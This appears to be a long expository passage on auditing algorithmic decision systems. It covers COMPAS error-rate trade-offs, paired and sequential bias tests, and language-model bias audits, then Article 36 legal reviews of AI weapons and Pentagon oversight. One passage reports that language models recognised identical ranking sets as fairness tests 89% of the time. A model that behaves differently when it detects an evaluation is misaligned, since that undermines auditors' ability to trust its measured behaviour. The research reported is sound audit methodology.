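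The argument over COMPAS was about which of these measures to use. The program gives scores from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anything above "low", meaning 5 or more, as a flag. The results for defendants with two years of records were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
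| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that flagged defendants of both races reoffended at nearly the same rate, as the last row shows. Other critics of ProPublica found that COMPAS was also calibrated.

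Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were describing the same fact. If p is the base rate, then in any group

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula comes from counting correct and wrongful flags. A system correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrongful ones, so the wrongful flags make up a share p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of people without the trait, gives the false positive rate.

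Suppose a benefits agency uses one fraud detector in two regions. In both, 60% of the claims it flags are fraudulent (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 30% of frauds (an FNR of 0.3). In the first region, 30% of claims are fraudulent, so among 1,000 claims the detector catches 210 of 300 frauds and wrongly flags 140 of the 700 honest claimants, or 20%. In the second region, 15% of claims are fraudulent, so among 1,000 claims it catches 105 of 150 frauds and wrongly flags 70 of the 850 honest claimants, or about 8%. An honest claimant in the first region is more than twice as likely to face an investigation, even though a flag is equally reliable in both regions and the detector misses the same share of fraud.

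Adjusting the software cannot remove the conflict. If base rates differ between groups and some flags are wrong, a system with equal positive predictive values must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for calibrated scores at about the same time.

A developer can only choose which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend, compared with 28% now, to bring the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the white rate while keeping the PPVs equal. Courts could instead set different thresholds for each race and let the PPVs differ. She thinks this may be the better option in some cases, though a defendant flagged at a score that would clear someone of another race could reasonably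 object.

Choosing a measure therefore means choosing whose concerns to prioritize. An honest claimant cares about the false positive rate because it is her chance of being wrongly investigated. The investigator cares more about the positive predictive value (PPV), because a low PPV means more wasted visits. Statistics can't settle this disagreement because fairness, as Chouldechova writes, is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

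She also shows how to calculate the harm from a gap in error rates. Suppose judges gave the maximum sentence to everyone the program flagged and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference between the two groups' average sentences would equal the gap between maximum and minimum multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the maximum is a year longer than the minimum, the COMPAS gap of 21 points means that Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months longer on average. But some risk scores are used to decide who gets support after a conviction. In those cases a wrongful flag brings extra help, and the group with the lower false positive rate may be the one with reason to complain. An auditor therefore needs to know what happens to people after a flag to tell which group the gap hurts.

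Different fairness measures can give very different results for the same model. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, with a constraint that it should give the favourable prediction to men and women at similar rates. On one standard dataset, those rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points, but among people who did earn that much, the gap was 32 points. The model would pass a regulator's test for equal selection rates but fail a test for equal treatment of qualified people.

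All the error measures also depend on the label being right. For COMPAS, the label comes from arrests and charges, but many people who commit crimes are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often, that group's base rate will look too high and its error rates will be wrong. A later section describes a health-care system with a similar fault because it used cost as its label for illness.

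Auditors can also make mistakes in their data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica assembled its data had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and PPVs in the table above are therefore too high. Correcting the error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stood.

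### Changing one attribute at a time

Comparisons between groups can't show why their outcomes differ. In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for one attribute, such as race or sex, and sees whether the decision changes. Social scientists used this method on human employers long before they used it on software. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious job applications under names that signalled the applicant's race.

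Software makes paired tests much easier because an auditor can rerun the same case as often as she likes. Galhotra and colleagues used this ability to define causal discrimination as the share of possible inputs for which changing only the chosen attribute changes the decision. As with the tax tests in the previous section, the auditor doesn't need to know the right answer, only that the two answers should match.

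Paired tests catch discrimination that doesn't show up in outcome rates. In one of the paper's invented examples, a bank's loan software approves the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and a random 30% of purple applicants. The approval rates are identical, but the software ignores purple applicants' savings. In another, the software favours purple applicants in some cases and penalises them in others, so the differences cancel out. Switching the colour on individual applications would reveal the problem in both examples.

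The researchers' tool, Themis, automated the process. The user supplies a list of the system's inputs and the values each can take. Themis then

1. generates a random applicant and records the system's decision;
2. changes the chosen attribute, leaves everything else alone, and runs the system again;
3. counts the applicant as a case of discrimination if the decision changes;
4. repeats this with new applicants until the margin of error around the discrimination rate is small enough.

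Researchers tested 20 versions of eight decision systems, including 12 that other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination. One of the 12 was a decision tree for predicting income, built to treat men and women fairly. Its rates of favourable outcomes for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing sex alone changed the result for 11.27% of the generated people, and changing race alone did so for 38.4%. The developers had reduced the disparity they measured, but the tree could still discriminate in ways they hadn't measured.

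Themis picks its test cases at random, and later tools use a more targeted search. Aequitas, for example, starts with random cases and then looks for more discrimination near the ones that revealed it, according to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019).

Paired tests would have found no bias in Amazon's delivery software, because race was not one of its inputs and so could not be switched. The same problem arises whenever a system relies on proxies. If an auditor changes an applicant's race but not her postcode, school or employer, the test measures only the direct effect of race, and possibly on a combination of facts that few real people have. To change the proxies as well, the auditor has to decide which of them count as part of race, which is another value judgement.

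An auditor with more access can look for proxies in the model's reasoning. Ferrara describes a method that measures how much each input contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions alone. If the second model predicts the group better than chance, the system treats the groups differently, even if their overall outcomes match. The auditor still has to decide whether the difference is justified.

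### How many cases an audit needs

A bias audit can miss a real difference because it looked at too few people. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of one group and 12% of another. To detect the gap, an auditor needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88] / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

people in each group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. Since only people who should not have been flagged can be wrongly flagged, all 3,800 must come from among them. With 500 in each group, the auditor would miss the gap about five times in six.

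Small groups produce false alarms as well. If an employer selects men and women with the same 10% probability and an auditor examines 50 of each, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about seven times in ten by chance alone. An auditor who applies the four-fifths rule to samples like this will mostly be reporting chance differences. Groups of this size are common when auditors examine subgroups defined by several traits, such as older Black women.

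*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) found the same problem with a measure that compares how well a model ranks people in two groups. With 500 people in each group, its test reached 80% power only for large differences. Power fell further when one group was much smaller than the other or one outcome was rare, which is normal in fraud detection.

Ferrara proposes replacing fixed cut-offs with tests that adapt to the size of the group, and reporting a "no-power zone" where the data are too few to show unfairness either way. This is an improvement because readers can then tell whether a test found no bias or had too little data to detect it. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) defines the size of a bias by how few people it takes to detect it. On that definition, a gap between error rates of 1% and 3% is much worse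 than one between 10% and 12%, because the first can be detected with only about 770 people per group. The definition reflects that 3% is three times 1%, but both gaps harm two extra people in every hundred, and it isn't obvious that the people harmed by the second gap matter less.

Automated audits can run more tests, but they can still miss small biases and report uncertain ones. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports paired tests of language models, with 766 to 2,500 pairs for each suspected bias. Because the method checks many suspected biases at once, it requires strong evidence for each, and it could reliably detect only effects of about 4 to 5 percentage points or more. The 52 biases it reported averaged 3.4 points, so it probably missed others of that size. For 17 of the 52, the confidence interval included zero.

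Tests on a live system can be expensive, so auditors would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. A sequential test lets them do this by setting a stopping rule in advance that accounts for repeated checks of the results. If they instead ran an ordinary statistical test after every new case and stopped when it showed a violation, each check would be another chance for a false alarm.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues studied a bias test for an outside auditor who sees only a system's decisions. The regulator tolerates a gap of up to five percentage points between the rates for men and women. After each decision, the auditor compares how well two pairs of rates fit the results so far: the best-fitting pair that differ by more than five points, and the best-fitting pair that don't. She declares a violation if the first fits 16 times better, and compliance if the second fits 4.75 times better.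 If neither happens within 4,000 decisions, or before the available cases run out, the audit is inconclusive. The bar for a violation is higher because the test aims for a 5% risk of condemning a compliant system and a 20% risk of clearing a noncompliant one, although the researchers don't guarantee those exact rates. These targets build a value judgment into the audit, that a false accusation is worse than a missed violation.

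Researchers ran a bias audit 20 times on each of several income-prediction models, using an older census dataset called Adult and newer survey data from California. Some audits compared how often the models predicted high incomes for men and for women. Others made the same comparison only among people who actually had high incomes.

| Data and people compared | True gap | Average decisions examined | Results of 20 audits |
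|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, everyone | 17.2 points | 191 | 20 violation |
| California, everyone | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 15 violation, 5 inconclusive |
| Adult, high earners | 8.2 points | 2,492 | 6 violation, 14 inconclusive |
| Adult, high earners (another model) | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 4 violation, 16 inconclusive |
| California, high earners | 0.9 points | 1,257 | 18 compliance, 2 violation |

The test caught large violations quickly, but most audits were inconclusive when the true gap was two or three points over the limit. In the last row, two of the 20 audits wrongly failed a model that was well within the limit. For high earners in the Adult dataset, a conventional audit of all 3,362 available cases was right every time, but it had to be, because the researchers had used the same cases to define the right answer. A real auditor also wants to know how the model will treat future applicants.

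Access to the model's raw internal scores sometimes helped the auditor. In the second row, it reduced the number of cases needed from 2,349 to about 700, but among high earners it brought no consistent benefit. A gap in scores is also not quite the same as a gap in decisions.

A single audit of a system near the legal limit for bias is weak evidence, whether the system passes or fails. The auditor can publish the estimated gap and its margin of error along with the verdict, and repeat the audit on fresh cases. The regulator has to decide beforehand what an inconclusive result means. If it counts as a pass, a vendor can improve its chances of passing by limiting how many queries an auditor may make.

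### How the form of a test affects the result

When the system is a language model, the wording and layout of the test may also influence the answer. Martin Lukk's FairFund-Bench, a 2026 test involving requests for charitable aid, suggested that this is one reason earlier audits disagreed about whether such models favour or penalise minority applicants. The same models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side.

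Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In each field, they paired each of 12 nameless profiles with each of 40 names chosen to signal race and sex. Five language models then scored each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked applications in sets of four. The researchers sent 40,726 requests in all and fixed the main comparison before collecting the data.

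The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applications with Black names scored an average of 0.047 points higher than those with white names, about half the advantage Lukk had found.

The order of the list had a larger measured effect than race or sex. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking. The effect of being first was 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or sex was 0.049. The interval around the difference includes zero, so the study doesn't prove that position matters more, but it does show that position can matter enough to spoil an audit. If an auditor always lists the white candidate first, the advantage of being first will look like racial bias. She can avoid this by rotating the order so that each group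 appears equally often in each place, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

Obvious paired tests were useless for rankings. When four applications differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties were not a special effort to hide racial preferences. The instructions allowed ties, which are a sensible answer for otherwise identical applications. But when asked in an open question what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% for sets in which the candidates also differed in quality. To learn how a model ranks real applicants, an auditor has to use sets of candidates who differ in quality, with the groups balanced at each level of quality.

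The researchers nearly mistook a difference in application quality for racial bias. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.42 points lower than white applicants. But the applications assigned to Black applicants were weaker to begin with, averaging 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for white applicants. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect disappeared. An audit report should include the average quality of the applications in each group, which is easy to check.

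A finding of no bias means little unless the auditor shows that her test could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. After collecting 12,000 more ranked hiring applications, they could rule out a penalty against Black applicants in hiring as large as the biggest ranking penalty in Lukk's study, but not in lending or triage.

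Recommended precautions include using several question formats, planting known disparities, and checking the make-up of every group compared. An employer who cleared a model by having it score applicants one at a time would need another test before using it to rank them. Auditors also have to choose which signals of race to test. A name is a weak indication of race, and Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models made racist decisions about people based on their dialect. A model that ignores an applicant's name may still mark the applicant down for writing in a particular dialect.

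## Legal review and testing of weapons before use

ProPublica could compare error rates because COMPAS had already scored thousands of defendants. An auditor of a weapon can't wait for that kind of evidence, since each false positive may mean a civilian's death. International humanitarian law therefore requires most states to examine a new weapon before they use it.

A defender of the existing law can argue that this weapons review is already the audit that critics of military AI want. An audit needs a standard, and civilian software may not have an agreed one, as the dispute over livers shows. The law of war provides one. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and they must take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians. The rule of proportionality also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared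 with the military advantage. The reviewer works for the state that wants the weapon, so she can ask for designs and test results that an outsider would never see. She can also block the weapon or restrict its use, whereas ProPublica could only publish what it found.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether any international law that binds it would prohibit using the new item "in some or all circumstances". The word "some" lets a reviewer approve a weapon for one use and forbid another.

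The treaty doesn't define its main terms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) works out what they mean for AI. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks. A means of warfare is equipment, other than a weapon, that directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the general way a force uses either, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with swarms of drones.

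The duty to review a weapon begins while a state is only studying the idea, when a light review is enough. The state needs a fuller review once development starts, and it must check again before the weapon enters service, though this last check can be quick if the earlier review went well. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and can't rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's review. The buyer may also plan to use the weapon in a way the seller never considered.

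Article 36 does not specify who should conduct the review, so a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser may do it. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review complex AI. The reviewer has to understand how developers trained and tested the system, and know human rights and environmental law as well as the law of war.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Others may do so quietly, but most parties probably don't meet their obligation to review them, so the law can't be relied on to ensure that new weapons are audited.

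The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, which contains Article 36, yet both review weapons. The United States does so as policy and denies that Article 36 is part of customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined. Buchan thinks all states have a duty narrower than Article 36. The Geneva Conventions oblige them to ensure respect for humanitarian law, and in his view a state can't do that without checking a weapon before fielding it. This duty would not require states to review early ideas still under study, or to check weapons against other branches of law.

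### How the United States reviews weapons

Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by an army lawyer and a West Point law professor, describes the Army's process. A division of the Judge Advocate General's office asks whether the weapon's design would cause unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a category that the law bans. If the weapon passes, the lawyers consider how the Army plans to use it and may recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement.

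Most weapons pass these three questions easily because the questions concern a weapon's nature. A rifle, for example, isn't indiscriminate by nature, even though a soldier can fire it indiscriminately. In an autonomous weapon system, some of the soldier's choices are built into the weapon, so a lawyer who asks only about its nature may miss them.

The Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it has a separate part on verification and testing. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

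Critics doubt how much the senior review adds. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revised directive still allows officials to waive the review in some cases. Breaking Defense (2023) recalled that in 2019, seven years after the directive's first version, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The review therefore had no track record by then, perhaps only because no weapon had combined a high degree of autonomy with the potential to kill.

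In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so the 2023 text was due for replacement by early September. The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into statute. The phrase about human judgment has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft tries to define it, partly by requiring that operators can supervise a system and shut it down. It would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for showing that systems work against an enemy who adapts, though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

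### A targeting system under review

Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that selects and attacks targets using criteria its designers programmed. Suppose an army wants it to patrol a supply road and sends it to a reviewer.

The reviewer starts with how the army expects to use the weapon, because Article 36 does not require her to consider every possible misuse. If the army expects to use it on a supply road, she needs to know who else travels there, since a road past a market calls for a different review than one through empty desert.

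Next she looks for prohibited effects. If no treaty bans the weapon outright, she checks it against general rules, such as the ban on causing unnecessary suffering. A machine gun passes this check. Buchan thinks that using incendiary weapons against people causes unnecessary suffering, so if the vehicle carried one, he would have her approve it only for use against structures and vehicles with nobody in or near them.

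Distinction is harder to assess in advance. Buchan compares two soldiers who fire into a dense wood after hearing movement. The first has heard only a rustle, so her attack is probably indiscriminate. The second is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from that wood, so her attack is probably lawful. The sound may be identical in both cases, and a vehicle with no input for intelligence reports would then treat them alike. The reviewer therefore has to ask what information the vehicle can use besides sensor data.

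She then reviews the test evidence. Suppose the developers tested the vehicle on 1,000 people, half playing fighters and half playing civilians, and it marked 90% of the fighters and 2% of the civilians as targets. The table applies these invented rates to the people living along the road.

| | Test range | Supply road |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Fighters among them | 500 | 200 |
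| Fighters marked | 450 | 180 |
| Civilians marked | 10 | 196 |
| Share of marked people who are civilians | 2% | 52% |

The software is the same in both columns, but on the road there are 49 civilians for every fighter, so even a small false positive rate produces more wrongful targets than correct ones. A report that "98% of marked people were fighters" is true of the test range but would badly mislead a commander on the road. The reviewer should ask for the two error rates separately and for an estimate of how many civilians the vehicle will meet.

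She also needs to know how many tests the developers ran in each set of conditions. If they sent 30 civilians past the vehicle in heavy rain and it marked none, the result would be too weak to support approval for use in rain. A system that wrongly marks 9% of civilians would still get through 30 such trials without a mistake about one time in seventeen.

Even a long record of success may not show that a system will comply with the law. Buchan points out that developers can't always explain why a neural network, a model that learns its own patterns from data, behaves as it does. Without an explanation, he writes, its compliance with the law "may be more luck than judgement". The system may have learned to recognise something that accompanied fighters on the test range but doesn't elsewhere. An enemy can also exploit this weakness, for example by altering the look of a school bus so that the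 software mistakes it for a military transport.

Buchan also warns that developers may train a system on incomplete or biased data. Such a system could harm civilians by mistaking them for threats, if it has learned to treat something they share with fighters as a mark of the enemy. It could also harm them by failing to detect them at all, as with the wheelchair users in Blanchard and Bruun's example.

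These errors call for different tests. A civilian taken for a fighter is a false positive, which the reviewer can find by checking the people the system marked. An undetected civilian never appears in the system's output. Even when the target is a real military one, the estimate of civilian harm may then be too low, and the commander may approve a strike she would have refused had she known who was there. To find this error, testers have to place many kinds of people in the scene, keep their own count, and compare it with the system's. Records of past operations won't help if the same software produced them.

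Proportionality depends on the value of the target and on who is nearby, so a commander usually has to judge it at the time. The reviewer can still ask whether the system makes that judgment harder. Buchan's example is Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people to their homes so the military can strike them there. A home is likely to contain a family, and some of the people tracked have been low-ranking, so the system's purpose creates a risk of excessive harm before anyone has chosen a target. He argues that a review must warn commanders of this risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack.

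Precautions are steps that could reduce the harm, such as waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller bomb. The reviewer should look at timing here, because an operator who is supposed to call off mistaken attacks can't do so in practice if the vehicle fires two seconds after it marks a target.

Finally, the reviewer writes the conditions of use. In Buchan's example, the vehicle distinguishes fighters from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. She can give commanders a checklist that limits its use to low speed, stable ground and good weather. For a less predictable system, she might allow only defensive use or require direct human control throughout. If no workable condition makes the weapon lawful, she can refuse to approve it.

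A written condition on a weapon's use depends on soldiers remembering it, even when they are tired. Buchan quotes the legal scholar Marco Sassòli, who writes that a review may instead require changes in construction that make certain uses impossible. For instance, the vehicle's gun could lock above a set speed. An inspector can check such a lock in the code with the methods described earlier for benefits rules.

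### Software that recommends targets

Much military AI doesn't fire weapons. If the law doesn't count a decision-support system as a weapon, nobody has to review it, however much officers rely on its recommendations.

The gap is widest in the United States, which reviews "weapons or weapon systems" and not means of warfare in general. Software can still count as part of a weapon system if it is integral to the weapon. Buchan says this is true of Israel's Iron Dome, because its software carries out every step from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. A program that lists targets for people to study is less clearly integral to a weapon, and the same question applies to Maven, a Pentagon system that finds and identifies objects in imagery. It isn't entirely clear whether such software falls outside legal review, because another Pentagon directive, according to the Lieber Institute, requires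 purchases of information systems as well as weapons to comply with the law of armed conflict.

Buchan's remedy is to use the treaty's broader term, "means of warfare". A system that collects or processes information for choosing targets fits this term, and so falls under Article 36, because it directly affects a force's ability to attack. On this reading, a party to the protocol would have to review Lavender, the Israeli system that marks people as suspected fighters, but not software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

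This is a sensible place to draw the line, because it depends on what the software does to the people it identifies. Having a human make the final decision is a poor reason to skip the review. Caseworkers in Colorado also had the final say and approved vast numbers of the computer's mistakes. But Buchan's reading can't bind the United States, which would have to change its own policy.

That policy matters more as software takes over from humans in initiating military actions. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine for choosing targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg News obtained the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates each action. It envisages a shift to systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, and says the speed of future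 warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

The document also warns that forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. Its new material on reducing civilian harm appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

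The doctrine describes a possible future, so it doesn't prove that any such system is in use. If forces adopted it, each program in the chain might count as decision support while the chain as a whole started attacks that a human could only interrupt. In a state bound by Article 36, a reviewer could treat this as a new method of warfare and examine the whole chain. American policy has no equivalent requirement.

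### Updates after approval

A reviewer approves a particular version of a system, but developers may change it the following week. The Lieber Institute's article describes a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon system no longer recognises the tanks as military targets. Its developers can retrain the software to recognise them, perhaps within hours, but the enemy then tries something else. This raises the question of whether lawyers must review every update.

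Under the Army's rules, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates the original legal opinion. The new software is still intended to destroy tanks, but its effects are less certain. A model that has learned to accept tyres as part of a tank's outline may also fire at a farm lorry with tyres piled on the back, an error that the first review had ruled out.

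Buchan would require a new review after a material change, such as allowing software that defends a country's own networks to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't require one. This test is easy to apply to a change of purpose, but it doesn't settle the case of the tyres. Retraining a neural network may alter its behaviour on images unrelated to the update, so developers may not know whether a change is material until they have tested it.

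Systems that keep learning in the field pose a further problem, because they change without anyone issuing an update that could prompt a review. Australia's official guide extends review across the whole life of an autonomous weapon, including its time in service, and Damian Copeland and colleagues have argued for something similar. Buchan thinks Article 36 doesn't require continuous review, though he accepts that such systems can develop unlawful behaviour that thorough testing before use would not reveal. A cautious reviewer could approve a weapon only on the condition that it stops learning once it leaves the laboratory. Engineers would then have to release each improvement as a separate version, which someone could test.

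The Lieber Institute's article offers three ways to speed up reviews:

- Lawyers attached to units could write a first review, which more senior lawyers would approve as the weapon matured.
- Headquarters could review a basic system once, and leave later modifications to commanders and lawyers in the region where it is in use.
- A central board could take urgent cases first, with AI helping to sort the requests.

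The second proposal fits the tyre scenario best, because the lawyers in the region only have to judge what has changed. But Buchan doubts that reviewers in the field have the necessary expertise, and they would be reviewing an update that their own commander urgently wants. Headquarters could reduce both problems by supplying a fixed set of tests with the original approval. The tests would include many kinds of civilian vehicles, and every update would have to pass them before use. The lawyer in the field could then check the results without evaluating a neural network. An enemy's next trick might still involve something the tests left out, so headquarters would have to keep adding cases.

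The Pentagon is already shortening reviews for weapons that shoot down drones. A memorandum announced in autumn 2026 calls for legal reviews generally within 10 days after lawyers receive the necessary information, according to a press release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Different parts of the department will share completed reviews and will not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance on 10 November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

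Ten days may be enough to review a familiar weapon with good test data, and sharing reviews can spare lawyers a lot of duplicated work. But ten days is too long for a software update that troops need in hours. The memorandum also requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to give written reasons for any denial, but the press release mentions no similar requirement for approvals.

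### Secret reviews and outside scrutiny

States usually conduct weapons reviews in secret and classify the results. They have good reason to, since a report on when a weapon fails would help an enemy. But outsiders then can't tell whether a review was careful or whether it took place. Buchan writes that secrecy has led to doubts on both points and to uneven standards.

The usual remedy is for states to publish their methods while keeping their findings secret. France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures and agree on best practices. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly proposed good practices in 2022, and Australia published its guide in 2024. Publishing a method helps states that have no procedure and want to copy one. It also lets critics point out missing steps, but it can't show that a reviewer followed the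 steps for any particular weapon.

That requires someone from outside the programme to have access to the secret material. The US Senate's draft bill would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. Investigators with security clearance could use these records to compare a review's predictions with what happened.

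The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The report shows what an outsider with some access can learn about the Pentagon's policy on responsible AI, but it does not examine the Pentagon's legal reviews. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for the policy, covering matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The official who directed GAO's work told NPR that the tenets are not binding rules, though people at the Pentagon understood them to be important.

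GAO surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025 about one AI project each. The projects included tools for identifying targets and analysing surveillance. Four respondents said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which carries NPR's report. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

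More encouragingly, most respondents had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Some projects were at an early stage, when monitoring plans may not exist yet. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so. Six had identified risks in operating their system and four had not, possibly because their projects were safer or because they had not looked for risks.

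GAO's survey is better evidence of the problems that can occur than of how common they are. GAO cautioned that the ten projects it surveyed are too few to represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The survey also predates the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which put speed first.

GAO's findings about the central office are independent of the survey. In 2022 the Pentagon planned 64 efforts to put the tenets into practice, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, Military Times reports. The division responsible for the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to help parts of the department solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address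 the staffing, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

These shortages affect legal reviews too. A lawyer who wants to restrict a weapon to the conditions in which it works needs engineers to tell her what those conditions are. If nobody monitors the weapon afterwards, she won't learn that soldiers have used it outside them.

The January 2026 strategy also changed the policy's meaning: responsible AI now includes using models whose suppliers place no limits on lawful military uses. A project could therefore comply with the current policy by removing a restriction that an earlier official might have considered responsible.

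### Legality as the only test

Article 36 requires a legal review, but Buchan states that it does not require a review of whether a weapon meets moral standards or follows principles of responsible AI. The law already largely contains the moral standard, since distinction and proportionality exist to protect civilians. However, proportionality requires a commander to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage without fixing how much each one counts. Two designs could give civilian lives very different weights, and a reviewer might find both lawful.

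The Martens Clause in Additional Protocol I keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in situations that treaties don't address. Some lawyers think this is a separate obligation, so a reviewer must test every weapon against it, and a machine that kills without human control might fail. Two judges took a similar view in their dissents when the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in 1996. Buchan disagrees because states have not behaved as though the clause bound them in this way. He would use it only to help interpret other rules. The United States told a UN meeting in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon.

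Under Article 36, as Buchan reads it, a reviewer who finds a design lawful but callous has no ground for refusing it. A new treaty could settle this. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons that kill "morally repugnant" and wants a ban. Governments have discussed such weapons for years in a UN group of experts, and Buchan wrote in 2026 that they were still considering whether a new treaty is needed. On his reading, any state that joined one would have to review the affected weapons again because its legal obligations would have changed.

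## The argument that review misses moral indifference

Some critics of military AI think a reviewer can correctly find a weapon lawful and still miss the worst thing about it. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), argue that autonomous weapons turn killing into a process, and that the people who run it stop seeing their targets as people. If Renic and Schwarz are right, a lawyer or tester who looks for malfunctions won't find the problem, because the weapon is working as intended.

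### How a system can weaken restraint

Renic and Schwarz concede that every army uses systems, and that the law of war is itself a set of fixed rules that protects people from soldiers' moods. They object to what they call "intensified systematization", in which classifying people and calculating how to eliminate them crowd out everything else. They think autonomous weapons can't work in any other way.

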